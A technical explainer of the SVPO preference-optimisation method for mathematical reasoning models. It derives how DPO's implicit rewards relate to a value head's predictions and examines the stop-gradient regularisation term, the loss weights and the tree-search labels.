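# Matching implicit preference rewards to explicit value predictions with a stop-gradient loss term

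## Two ways to score an answer: probability ratios and a value head

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a human or another model has marked one answer in each pair as better. The trained model can then score any text without a separate scoring component, by how far its probabilities have moved from those of an earlier, frozen copy. The same model can also carry a value head, a small extra output layer that directly predicts how well an unfinished answer will turn out. The SVPO method, introduced by Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, puts both scores into one model and adds a loss term that pulls the first towards the second. Whether that term makes sense depends on what each score measures.

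### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). To learn from pairs, one needs some assumption that connects a judge's choices to an underlying quality. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every answer a number, its reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two rewards:

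$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to both rewards does not change this probability. No amount of preference data can therefore determine the absolute level of a reward.

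The older way to use such data has two stages. First, developers fit a reward model, typically a language model with a small linear layer that outputs one number per answer, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. Then they train a second language model, the policy $\pi$, with reinforcement learning so that its answers earn high rewards. A policy that chases the reward alone can drift into text on which the reward model is unreliable. The standard objective therefore charges it for drifting:

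$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after ordinary fine-tuning on good example answers. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the policy $\pi$, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

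### Reading the reward off the policy

This objective has an exact solution on paper. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, both terms fit inside one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now let $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Dividing $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ by $Z(x)$ gives probabilities that add up to one. Write $\pi^*$ for that distribution. The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second part does not depend on the policy, and the first part reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is

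$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, it is the reference policy with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is so expensive to estimate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got around this by solving for the reward instead of the policy:

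$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so when one subtracts the reward of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one, $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Replacing the ideal policy $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives

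$$u = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Each of the two terms is the implicit reward of one answer, and $u$ is the implicit reward difference. Putting $u$ into the Bradley-Terry model and taking the negative logarithm yields the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(u)$$

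The method then needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution loses no generality. Two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preferences and the same best policy, and every such family of rewards contains one member that has the form of a log-ratio. However, the implicit reward has no meaningful zero. It can rank answers to one prompt, but comparing its level across prompts is not very informative.

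DPO caught on quickly. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models that used it or a variant. He notes that it performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, but that developers keep using it because it is much simpler to run.

### One pair in numbers

Suppose the two models assign these log-probabilities to a pair of answers, with $\beta = 0.1$. The figures are invented, but their relative sizes are plausible for short answers.

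| Answer | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −42 | −45 | +3 | +0.3 |
| Rejected | −50 | −48 | −2 | −0.2 |

The implicit reward difference is $u = 0.3 - (-0.2) = 0.5$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means a judge has a 62% chance of preferring the first answer, and the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$. At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy were the same model, so $u$ was 0 and the loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

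Training moves each parameter against the gradient (the derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter), which raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Both effects are weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$, which is 0.05 at the start, about 0.038 once $u$ has reached 0.5, and about 0.095 for a pair that the model ranks badly wrong, say $u = -3$. The weighting matters because the language model could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without it.

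The loss depends only on the gap, so a policy can also reach $u = 0.5$ by making both answers less likely, with log-ratios of −2 and −7. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found in *From r to Q* that when DPO starts from a fine-tuned model, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers both fall during training while the gap between them widens.

### Partial answers and their value

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The log-probability of an answer is therefore a sum over its tokens, and so is the implicit reward:

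$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Stopping this sum at any token gives a score for an unfinished answer. The individual terms also seem to carry some information. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and planted two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The per-token implicit rewards changed at the false words and stayed at about the same level elsewhere, even though the model was trained only on judgements of whole summaries. The paper presents this as an early sign, since it rests on checking a few examples by eye.

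Reinforcement learning has useful terms for describing unfinished answers. A state is the prompt plus the partial answer written so far. An action adds text, and the next state is the old one with that text appended, so the only randomness is in what the policy writes. In *From r to Q* each action is a single token. Chen and colleagues instead use steps, where a step is one stage of a worked solution and may be dozens of tokens long. Each of their preference pairs consists of two partial solutions that differ only in the last step. The shared tokens contribute equally to both implicit rewards and cancel, just as $Z(x)$ did, so $u$ depends only on the last step.

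The value function $V(s)$ is the expected reward from state $s$ if the policy continues writing. Suppose a mathematics problem gives a reward of +1 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one and nothing before the end. If the policy solves the problem from state $s$ with probability $p$, then $V(s) = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. A partial solution that the policy completes correctly three times in four has a value of 0.5, and one it completes correctly half the time has a value of 0. Because a value function predicts how the policy will finish, it changes when the policy gets better or worse at completing answers, whereas a reward model scores an answer as it stands.

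A value head can learn such a forecast with few extra parameters. The network already represents the text so far as a long vector, called its hidden state, and one layer uses this vector to compute the probabilities of the next token. Chen and colleagues add a second linear layer that turns the same vector into a single number. A tanh function then maps that number into the range from −1 to 1, which suits rewards of ±1. With a hidden state of 4,096 entries, this adds about four thousand parameters to a model of several billion. By contrast, in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that the older two-stage method usually uses, the value function is normally another large language model that developers must train alongside the policy.

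A value head is used to choose between partial answers during generation. In step-level beam search, the model samples several candidates for the next step, the value head scores each resulting state, and the search keeps the best few and repeats. Without such a score, the simplest option is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Probability can be a poor guide, since a common mistake may well be the most probable next step.

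Chen and colleagues fault DPO for discarding the value function. DPO does not train one, but in *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues proved that if a policy is exactly optimal for the KL-regularised objective, searching for its most probable continuation is equivalent to searching with the reward and the matching optimal value function. In theory, a DPO policy therefore already contains what a search needs. Rafailov and colleagues tested this search on a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge on 256 held-out prompts. Keeping five candidate texts during the search instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate dropped, which the paper attributes to over-optimisation of the learned reward. Real policies are not exactly optimal, so a search over their probabilities inherits any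 errors in those probabilities. A value head adds a second estimate that can be learned from how solutions actually ended.

### Two scales

A model with a value head can compare two partial answers using either the implicit reward difference $u$ or the explicit value difference $v$, which is the value head's output for the preferred text minus its output for the rejected text. Both differences are positive when the model ranks the pair correctly, but they have different units.

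A gap of 0.5 means different things for $v$ and $u$. If the value head is accurate, $v = 0.5$ means that the better step raises the chance of a correct final answer by 25 percentage points, for example from 50% to 75%. A gap of $u = 0.5$ describes how much training has changed the odds of the preferred text against the rejected one, relative to the reference policy, and does not measure how often the solution ends correctly. With $\beta = 0.1$, training has multiplied those odds by $e^5$, or about 148. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is about 2.7.

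The two scores also differ in range. The value head's outputs lie between −1 and 1, so two of them can differ by at most 2, whereas $u$ is a sum over tokens and has no upper limit. Suppose each of the 60 tokens in a preferred step has gained 0.5 in log-probability, while the rejected step has not changed. At $\beta = 0.1$ this gives $u = 3$, a larger gap than the value head can produce. DPO alone does not limit this growth. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) report in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that its implicit rewards tend towards infinite size.

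Anyone who wants the two gaps to agree also has to decide which of them should give way. SVPO penalises the squared difference between $u$ and $v$ but treats $v$ as a fixed target, and for this it needs a stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}[\cdot]$. A stop-gradient passes a number forward unchanged when the program computes the loss. When the program then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, the stop-gradient returns zero, as Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, define it, so no correction flows back through that number. In the software library PyTorch the operation is PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach*, and the penalty takes one line:

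```python
penalty = (u - v.detach()) ** 2   # v enters as a plain number; only u passes a gradient back
```

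## The SVPO loss and how it is trained

SVPO learns from pairs of partial solutions to mathematics problems. A search program generates and labels the pairs without human judges. Chen and colleagues start with either DeepSeekMath-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model trained extensively on mathematical text, or Llama 3, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tune the model on 27,000 worked solutions to teach it a fixed format. Most steps contain a few sentences of reasoning, a piece of Python code, and the output that a Python interpreter returns. The last step states the final answer.

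### How the search scores a step

The roughly 15,000 questions come from the training sets of two public datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The search needs the correct final answer to each question but not a worked solution.

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree in which every node is a step, so that a path down from the question is a partial solution. It repeats four operations:

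1. Starting at the question, the program walks down to a node that has no children yet. At each fork it takes the step $a$ with the largest value of $Q(s,a) + c\,\bar\pi(a)\,\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}/(1+N(s,a))$. Here $N(s,a)$ counts earlier visits to the step, $N_{\text{parent}}$ counts visits to its parent, $\bar\pi(a)$ is the average probability of the step's tokens, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours steps that have done well, and the second favours probable steps that the program has rarely tried.
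2. The model samples several candidates for the next step. It samples at a fairly high temperature (0.6 to 1), which makes the candidates more varied.
3. If the next step ends the solution, the program checks the final answer and returns +1 for a correct one or −1 for a wrong one. If the solution is still unfinished, it returns 0.
4. The program passes this number back up the path. Each step on the path gains a visit, and its Q-value becomes the average of all the numbers it has received so far.

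Suppose a step receives 0, +1, +1 and −1 on its first four visits. Its Q-value moves from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.67, then to 0.25. The 0 came from an unfinished solution. Two of the three finished solutions were correct, and the average over those three is 0.33. Unfinished solutions pull Q-values towards 0, so a Q-value is only a rough estimate of the expected final reward.

For each question, the program builds trees until it has four complete, correct solutions or has built ten trees. This produced about 56,000 correct solutions. The search labels solutions without humans or GPT-4, as Chen and colleagues stress, but the 27,000 solutions that taught the model its format came from GPT-4 and human annotators.

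### Siblings, cousins and finished solutions

The search procedure comes largely from *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers, including Chen and Liao. The paper shows part of a search tree for this question: if $a^2$ varies inversely with $b^3$, and $a = 7$ when $b = 3$, what is $a^2$ when $b = 6$? The correct answer is 6.125.

| Node | Follows | What the step does | Q-value |
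|---|---|---|---|
| A | the question | Finds the constant, 7² × 3³ = 1323 | 0.30 |
| B | the question | Forgets to square the 7 and gets 0.875 | −0.67 |
| C | A | Divides 1323 by 6³ and gets 6.125 | 0.80 |
| D | A | Takes the square root as well and gets $a$ = 2.4748 | −0.31 |
| E | B | Answers 0.875 | −1 |
| F | C | Answers 6.125 | 1 |
| G | D | Answers 2.47 | −1 |
| H | D | Squares 2.4748 without code and answers 6.12293625 | −1 |

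SVPO's rules for making pairs are easy to apply to this tree. The program first marks every node that lies on a path to a correct final answer, here A, C and F. It then works down from the question. At each level it takes the marked child with the highest Q-value as the preferred step and draws the rejected ones at random from the unmarked nodes. At the second level, the preferred partial solution is the one that ends in C, and it can enter three kinds of pair:

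- D is a sibling of C, because both continue from A.
- E is a cousin. It sits at the same depth as C but continues from a different first step.
- G and H are finished wrong solutions at another depth.

Chen and colleagues use two siblings, one cousin and one finished solution, which gives roughly four rejected texts for every preferred one. If a tree contains no suitable wrong node, the program can take one from another tree for the same question. They chose these kinds of pair with beam search in mind, which keeps several partial solutions and has to compare candidates with different histories.

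Only siblings differ in just their last step, although the main text of the SVPO paper describes pairs in general this way. The partial solutions that end in C and E share only the question, so the implicit reward difference $u$ for that pair covers two steps on each side. For C and G, $u$ compares two steps after the question with three, but both sides share the first step, A, which cancels.

The labels also don't quite measure whether a step is right. Step D is valid mathematics, and Chen and colleagues describe it in the AlphaMath paper as redundant but correct. It is labeled as rejected because the model made mistakes afterwards, once confusing $a$ with $a^2$ and once multiplying incorrectly. This is reasonable for a value head, which predicts how the model will finish. But training will sometimes lower the policy's probability of a sound step because this particular model tends to make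 a mistake after it.

### Reading and pre-training the value head

The value head and the token-prediction layer share the same underlying network, the trunk. SVPO therefore needs only two full models in memory, the policy and the reference policy, whereas PPO typically also needs a reward model and a value model.

The program reads one number from the head per step, at the step's last token. In AlphaMath this token is normally the tag that closes the step. Because every step ends with the same tag, the score doesn't depend on which word comes last. The tag also comes after the output of the Python code, so the head's input includes the result of the calculation.

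A new head starts with random weights and predicts values close to 0. Chen and colleagues therefore train it before they use any preference pairs, with a loss that has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V_\phi(s) - \hat V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The first part is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of correct solutions token by token. The second is the squared error between the value head's output $V_\phi(s)$ and a target $\hat V(s)$. The target is the final reward if the last step in $s$ ends the solution, and the Q-value of that step otherwise. In the example tree, the target is 0.80 after step C and 1 after step F. Both parts train the trunk, so the network learns to write solutions and predict their value at the same time.

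### The three-part loss

The preference stage starts from this pre-trained model. Written with the implicit reward difference $u$ and the explicit value difference $v$, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SVPO}} = -\log\sigma(u) + \max(0,\, \gamma - v) + \big(u - \mathrm{sg}[v]\big)^2$$

The DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(u)$, trains the policy exactly as in ordinary DPO, and the value head has no part in it.

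The margin loss trains the value head. It is positive until the head's output for the preferred text exceeds its output for the other text by at least $\gamma$, and then it is zero. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the required gap corresponds to a difference of 25 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. The loss constrains only the gap, so it is zero for outputs of 0.9 and 0.4 and also for outputs of −0.4 and −0.9.

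Chen and colleagues add the regularisation term, $(u - \mathrm{sg}[v])^2$, to keep the two scores on a similar scale, and they block the gradient through $v$ to prevent the model from degenerating. The term therefore trains the policy to match the value head. Their abstract describes the reverse, an explicit value model that learns to replicate the implicit reward, but the stop-gradient prevents the term from training the value head directly. The head learns from the search results, through the margin loss and the squared error on Q-values.

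### Weights that the formula omits

In the appendix, Chen and colleagues give the three parts very different weights, although the main formula adds them without weights, as if they counted equally. They also add back both pre-training losses, because preference training can easily damage a model, so the loss they actually minimise has five parts.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| $\beta$, in the implicit reward | 0.1 |
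| $\gamma$, in the margin loss | 0.5 |
| Weight of the margin loss | 0.25 |
| Weight of the squared error on values | 0.25 |
| Weight of the regularisation term | 0.001 |
| Weight of the supervised loss | 5 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 |
| Batch size | 512 |
| Passes over the data | 1 |

The paper doesn't state a weight for the DPO loss, so it is presumably 1. The value loss and the regularisation term are easy to confuse because the paper describes both as mean squared errors. The value loss, which compares the head with the Q-values, has a weight of 0.25. The regularisation term, which compares the policy with the head, has a weight of 0.001.

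An invented case makes the difference concrete. Take the sibling pair of C and D from the tree. Suppose that, relative to the reference policy, training has raised the log-probability of step C by 5 and lowered that of step D by 7. Step A is common to both texts and cancels, so $u = 0.1 \times (5 + 7) = 1.2$. Suppose also that the value head gives 0.55 after C and 0.25 after D, so that $v = 0.30$. The three parts of the printed formula are then

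- DPO loss: $-\log\sigma(1.2) = 0.263$
- margin loss: $\max(0,\ 0.5 - 0.30) = 0.200$
- regularisation term: $(1.2 - 0.30)^2 = 0.810$

The value head's targets are the Q-values 0.80 and −0.31. Its squared errors are 0.0625 and 0.3136, so its loss is their average, 0.188. The supervised loss might be 0.2 per token for a model already fine-tuned on such solutions.

| Part | Trains | Unweighted | Weight | Weighted |
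|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | policy | 0.263 | 1 | 0.263 |
| Margin loss | value head | 0.200 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| Regularisation term | policy | 0.810 | 0.001 | 0.00081 |
| Sum of these three | | 1.273 | | 0.314 |
| Squared error on values | value head | 0.188 | 0.25 | 0.047 |
| Supervised loss | policy | 0.200 | 5 | 1.000 |

(All five also train the trunk.) Without weights, the regularisation term makes up 64% of the sum of the three parts. With the published weights, its share is about 0.25%, and it is smaller still once the supervised loss is added. The size of a loss is only a rough guide to its influence, since parameters respond to gradients, but anyone who implements the formula as printed will train a very different model from the one Chen and colleagues describe.

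In the example, the search results put C and D $0.80 - (-0.31) = 1.11$ apart. The regularisation term pulls $u$ towards 0.30, the gap that the value head currently predicts, and not towards 1.11. This target changes as the value head improves.

### Step-level beam search

After training, the value head guides the generation of solutions. Full tree search is slow because it revisits the same nodes many times, so Chen and colleagues replaced it in AlphaMath with step-level beam search, which only moves forward. SVPO uses the same procedure, which has two settings: $B_1$, the number of partial solutions to keep, and $B_2$, the number of next steps to sample for each.

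With $B_1 = 3$ and $B_2 = 5$, the model writes five possible next steps for each of three partial solutions. The value head scores the fifteen results, the program keeps the best three, and this repeats until the solutions are finished or reach a maximum length. The program then returns the solution with the highest value. With $B_1 = 1$, all candidates continue from the same partial solution, so the head only compares siblings. With a wider beam it must also compare cousins, which is why the training data includes cousin pairs.

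This search uses neither the implicit reward nor the reference policy. The regularisation term can therefore affect the search only indirectly, by changing which steps the policy proposes or by changing the shared trunk.

Measurements for AlphaMath, which has the same kind of head but none of SVPO's preference training, give an idea of the cost. These are averages on the MATH test problems:

| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per problem |
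|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 53.6% | 1.6 |
| Majority vote over 5 complete solutions | 61.8% | 2.9 |
| Beam search, $B_1 = 1$ | 62.8% | 3.1 |
| Beam search, $B_1 = 3$ | 66.3% | 2.3 |
| Full tree search, 40 simulations | 64.0% | 10.1 |

The wider beam was faster than the narrow one because it found shorter solutions, averaging 2.2 steps instead of 3.0. Majority voting, which samples five solutions and takes the most common answer, came within one percentage point of the narrow beam without using a value head. However, the narrow beam can show a user each step as soon as it is chosen, while majority voting has to wait for all five solutions.

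### What the public code contains

Chen and colleagues write in the SVPO paper that they have open-sourced the code, and they promise to release their customised versions of two frameworks, one for training and one for inference. The trained 7-billion-parameter model is available on Hugging Face. On its model card, they describe the accompanying code as the part that constructs step-level preference pairs, and they refer readers to AlphaMath for the tree search and beam search. They add that the code comes from an internal company codebase, so reproduced results may differ slightly from the published ones.

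The AlphaMath repository appears to be incomplete on the training side. According to SourcePulse's *Super_MARIO*, a third-party summary of that repository, the developers released implementation details for only some key functions of the training code, citing policy. The three-part loss does not appear in either description. It may be among those functions, but anyone who wants to repeat the training should expect to write the loss themselves. With the weights from the appendix, it takes a few lines of PyTorch:

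```python
loss = (
    -F.logsigmoid(u)                        # DPO loss
    + 0.25 * torch.clamp(0.5 - v, min=0)    # margin loss, gamma = 0.5
    + 0.001 * (u - v.detach()) ** 2         # regularisation term
    + 0.25 * value_loss                     # squared error against Q-values
    + 5.0 * sft_loss                        # supervised fine-tuning
)
```

Computing $u$ as Chen and colleagues did is harder, because their steps contain output from the Python interpreter and the formula doesn't specify whether the log-probabilities of those tokens count towards the implicit reward. For steps with long printed output, this choice could change $u$ considerably.

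## When the two differences should be equal

The regularisation term penalises any gap between $u$ and $v$, which makes sense only if there is a reason for the two to agree. Chen and colleagues argue mainly that the ranges of the two scores are compatible, and they list as a limitation that the link between the implicit reward and the value model still needs a more solid theoretical foundation. Part of that foundation can be derived in a few lines of algebra. If a policy is exactly optimal, its implicit reward difference equals a difference between two values. However, SVPO's value head learns to predict a different kind of value, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the two kinds are far apart.

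### From complete answers to prefixes

A prefix $s$ is the part of an answer written so far. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all complete answers that begin with it. The optimal policy gives a complete answer the probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, so

$$\pi^*(s\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \sum_{y \text{ begins with } s} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

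Every term in the sum contains the factor $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x)$, because every one of these answers begins with $s$. Moving it outside leaves an average over the ways in which the reference policy might finish the prefix:

$$\pi^*(s\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x)}{Z(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big|\, s\big]$$

Now define the soft-optimal value of a prefix as $V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta} \mid s]$. Before the model has written anything, the average covers all answers to the question, so $V^*(x) = \beta\log Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

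$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(s\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x)} = V^*(s) - V^*(x)$$

For two prefixes of answers to the same question, $V^*(x)$ cancels and the implicit reward difference is

$$u = V^*(s_w) - V^*(s_l)$$

The derivation doesn't use the lengths of the two prefixes or what they have in common, so the result holds for siblings, cousins and texts of different lengths. The soft-optimal value of a finished text is its reward.

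Rafailov and colleagues derived a token-level version of this link in *From r to Q*. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) use the equation for single complete answers in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, where $V^*(x)$ doesn't cancel and a model has to learn it. Zhang (2026) proves the version for prefixes in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* and also shows the converse. If a squared-error loss trains a policy to make each token's log-ratio, times $\beta$, match the change in $V^*$ that the token brings, then only the optimal policy has zero loss, provided that the data cover every possible text and the model can represent the optimum. A matching term that used exact soft-optimal values could, in principle, train the policy without any DPO loss.

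### What the identity assumes

For the two differences to be equal, the policy has to be optimal for the reward. It isn't at the start of training, when $u$ is 0 for every pair regardless of the values. *From r to Q* and similar results describe the optimal policy. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a more general formula that also covers policies that aren't optimal. The implicit reward of a complete answer equals its reward, minus the estimated value at the start, plus an error for every step. Each error is the mismatch between the value estimate at that step and the estimate one step later, and these errors can add up over a long answer.

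In another sense, every language model is already optimal for some reward. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, take the implicit reward of a complete answer as the reward and show that the implicit reward of a prefix is then its soft-optimal value. This holds for any policy, however it was trained, because the average of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the reference policy's continuations of $s$ is $\pi(s\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x)$. SVPO needs the implicit reward of complete answers to equal the ±1 reward for correctness, up to a constant for each question, which is a much stronger condition. Its DPO loss doesn't train the policy toward that, since it puts no limit on $u$.

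The identity also requires that the current state and the policy's action determine the next state. Plain text generation meets this requirement, but tool calls may not. Suppose a policy's only possible action is a tool call that returns a helpful result half the time and a useless one otherwise, and that the final reward is +1 after a helpful result and −1 after a useless one. The two resulting prefixes differ in value by 2, but $u = 0$ because both policies must give probability 1 to the only available action. Zhang also gives a counterexample with a single action, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) explains that the identity fails because, with random transitions, the intermediate values no longer cancel when the steps are added up.

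SVPO's Python interpreter normally returns the same output for the same code, so this premise holds well enough. The premise also suggests how to treat that output, which the SVPO formula doesn't specify. Neither policy writes the output, so given the code, it has the same probability under both and should contribute nothing to $u$. A reimplementation based on this justification should therefore leave the output tokens out of the log-ratio.

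Finally, the reward must come only at the end, and both prefixes must belong to the same question. SVPO meets both conditions. If each interpreter call carried a small penalty, the implicit reward would include the penalties already incurred, but a value head that predicts only future reward would not.

### Monte Carlo values and soft-optimal values

The remaining question is whether the value head predicts $V^*$. Its training targets are the Q-values from the tree search. The idealised version of such a target is the Monte Carlo value of a prefix, which is the plain average of final rewards over sampled continuations. The real Q-values also include zeros from unfinished solutions, and the search visits promising branches more often than ordinary sampling would.

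With rewards of ±1 and a success rate of $p$, the Monte Carlo value is $2p - 1$. Zhang gives the soft-optimal value for any two-valued reward, which here becomes

$$V^* = \beta\log\big[\,p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)\,e^{-1/\beta}\,\big]$$

If the reference policy completes one unfinished solution correctly 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, their Monte Carlo values are 0.8 and −0.8. The difference between these values is 1.6 for every $\beta$, while the soft-optimal difference depends on $\beta$. The last two columns show how much a policy would have to shift the odds of the better unfinished solution against the worse one, relative to the reference policy, for $u$ to equal each difference.

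| $\beta$ | $V^*$ at 90% | $V^*$ at 10% | Soft-optimal difference | Shift in odds, soft-optimal | Shift in odds, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 9 | 8.9 million |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 8.9 | 207 |
| 1 | 0.91 | −0.51 | 1.42 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.82 | −0.78 | 1.60 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

At SVPO's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the Monte Carlo target requires a factor of $e^{16}$, but the optimal policy has a factor of 9.

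A solution with a 10% chance of success has a soft-optimal value of 0.77 because $V^*$ measures the best possible continuation from here on, minus a penalty for diverging from the reference policy. One continuation in ten is correct, so a policy that restricts itself to those diverges by $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit, this leaves $1 - 0.23 = 0.77$. The Monte Carlo value instead measures how well the model does if it keeps making its old mistakes. When the penalty is small, a bad step lowers $V^*$ only slightly because later steps can repair it.

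The factor of 9 arises because, for small $\beta$, the optimal policy is almost the reference policy restricted to correct answers. If one prefix succeeds nine times as often as another, discarding the wrong answers multiplies its probability relative to the other's by 9.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the soft-optimal value always lies between the average reward and the highest reward that any continuation can reach, and that it tends to the average as $\beta$ grows and to the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks. For large $\beta$, Zhang gives the leading correction to the average as the variance of the reward divided by $2\beta$. In the example, the two prefixes have the same variance, 0.36, so the correction cancels. The differences therefore agree almost exactly at $\beta = 10$, although a policy with that $\beta$ barely moves from the reference policy.

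Multiplying $v$ by a constant would not solve the problem, because the mismatch varies from pair to pair. In the AlphaMath tree for $a^2$ and $b^3$, one can treat the Q-values of unfinished steps as if they were $2p - 1$, which is crude but good enough here. With $\beta = 0.1$:

| Preferred and rejected text | Monte Carlo difference | Soft-optimal difference |
|---|---|---|
| C and D, both unfinished | 1.11 | 0.10 |
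| A and B, both unfinished | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| C and E, where E is a finished wrong answer | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| F and G, both finished | 2.00 | 2.00 |

For finished answers, the Monte Carlo and soft-optimal values agree because the reward is known. When the rejected text is finished and wrong, the Monte Carlo difference is slightly too small, since that text can no longer be corrected. When both texts are unfinished, the Monte Carlo difference is about seven to twelve times too large. The margin loss adds to this excess by pushing $v$ up to 0.5 for every pair. A soft-optimal difference of 0.5 between two unfinished solutions would require one to be about 148 times as likely to succeed as the other.

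A more faithful target would be easy to compute, but it would require accurate estimates of small success rates. One could compute the success rate from the value head as $p = (1+V)/2$, put it into the formula for $V^*$, and match $u$ to the difference in $V^*$. But if a solution succeeds 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that eight sampled continuations all fail. The Monte Carlo estimate is then −1 instead of −0.8, while the soft-optimal estimate is −1 instead of 0.77. Zhang warns that a small $\beta$ makes estimates of $V^*$ depend heavily on rare successes, and proves that estimates from a finite sample are too low on average. A value head that learns from many similar prefixes should be less affected by this than an estimate from eight samples, but errors near $p = 0$ would still matter far more than they do now.

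### Siblings can match Monte Carlo values, but cousins usually can't

Zhang's analysis of local policy mirror descent partly supports Monte Carlo targets. This method chooses the next piece of text on the assumption that the old policy will write everything after it, and it penalizes divergence only in the piece being chosen. A bad step therefore loses a lot of reward, because no later step is expected to repair it. For siblings, $\beta$ times the difference in the resulting policy's log-ratios exactly equals the Monte Carlo difference. Shifting the odds by a factor of $e^{16}$ is then correct, because the better step yields 1.6 more reward and the divergence penalty is only 0.1 per unit.

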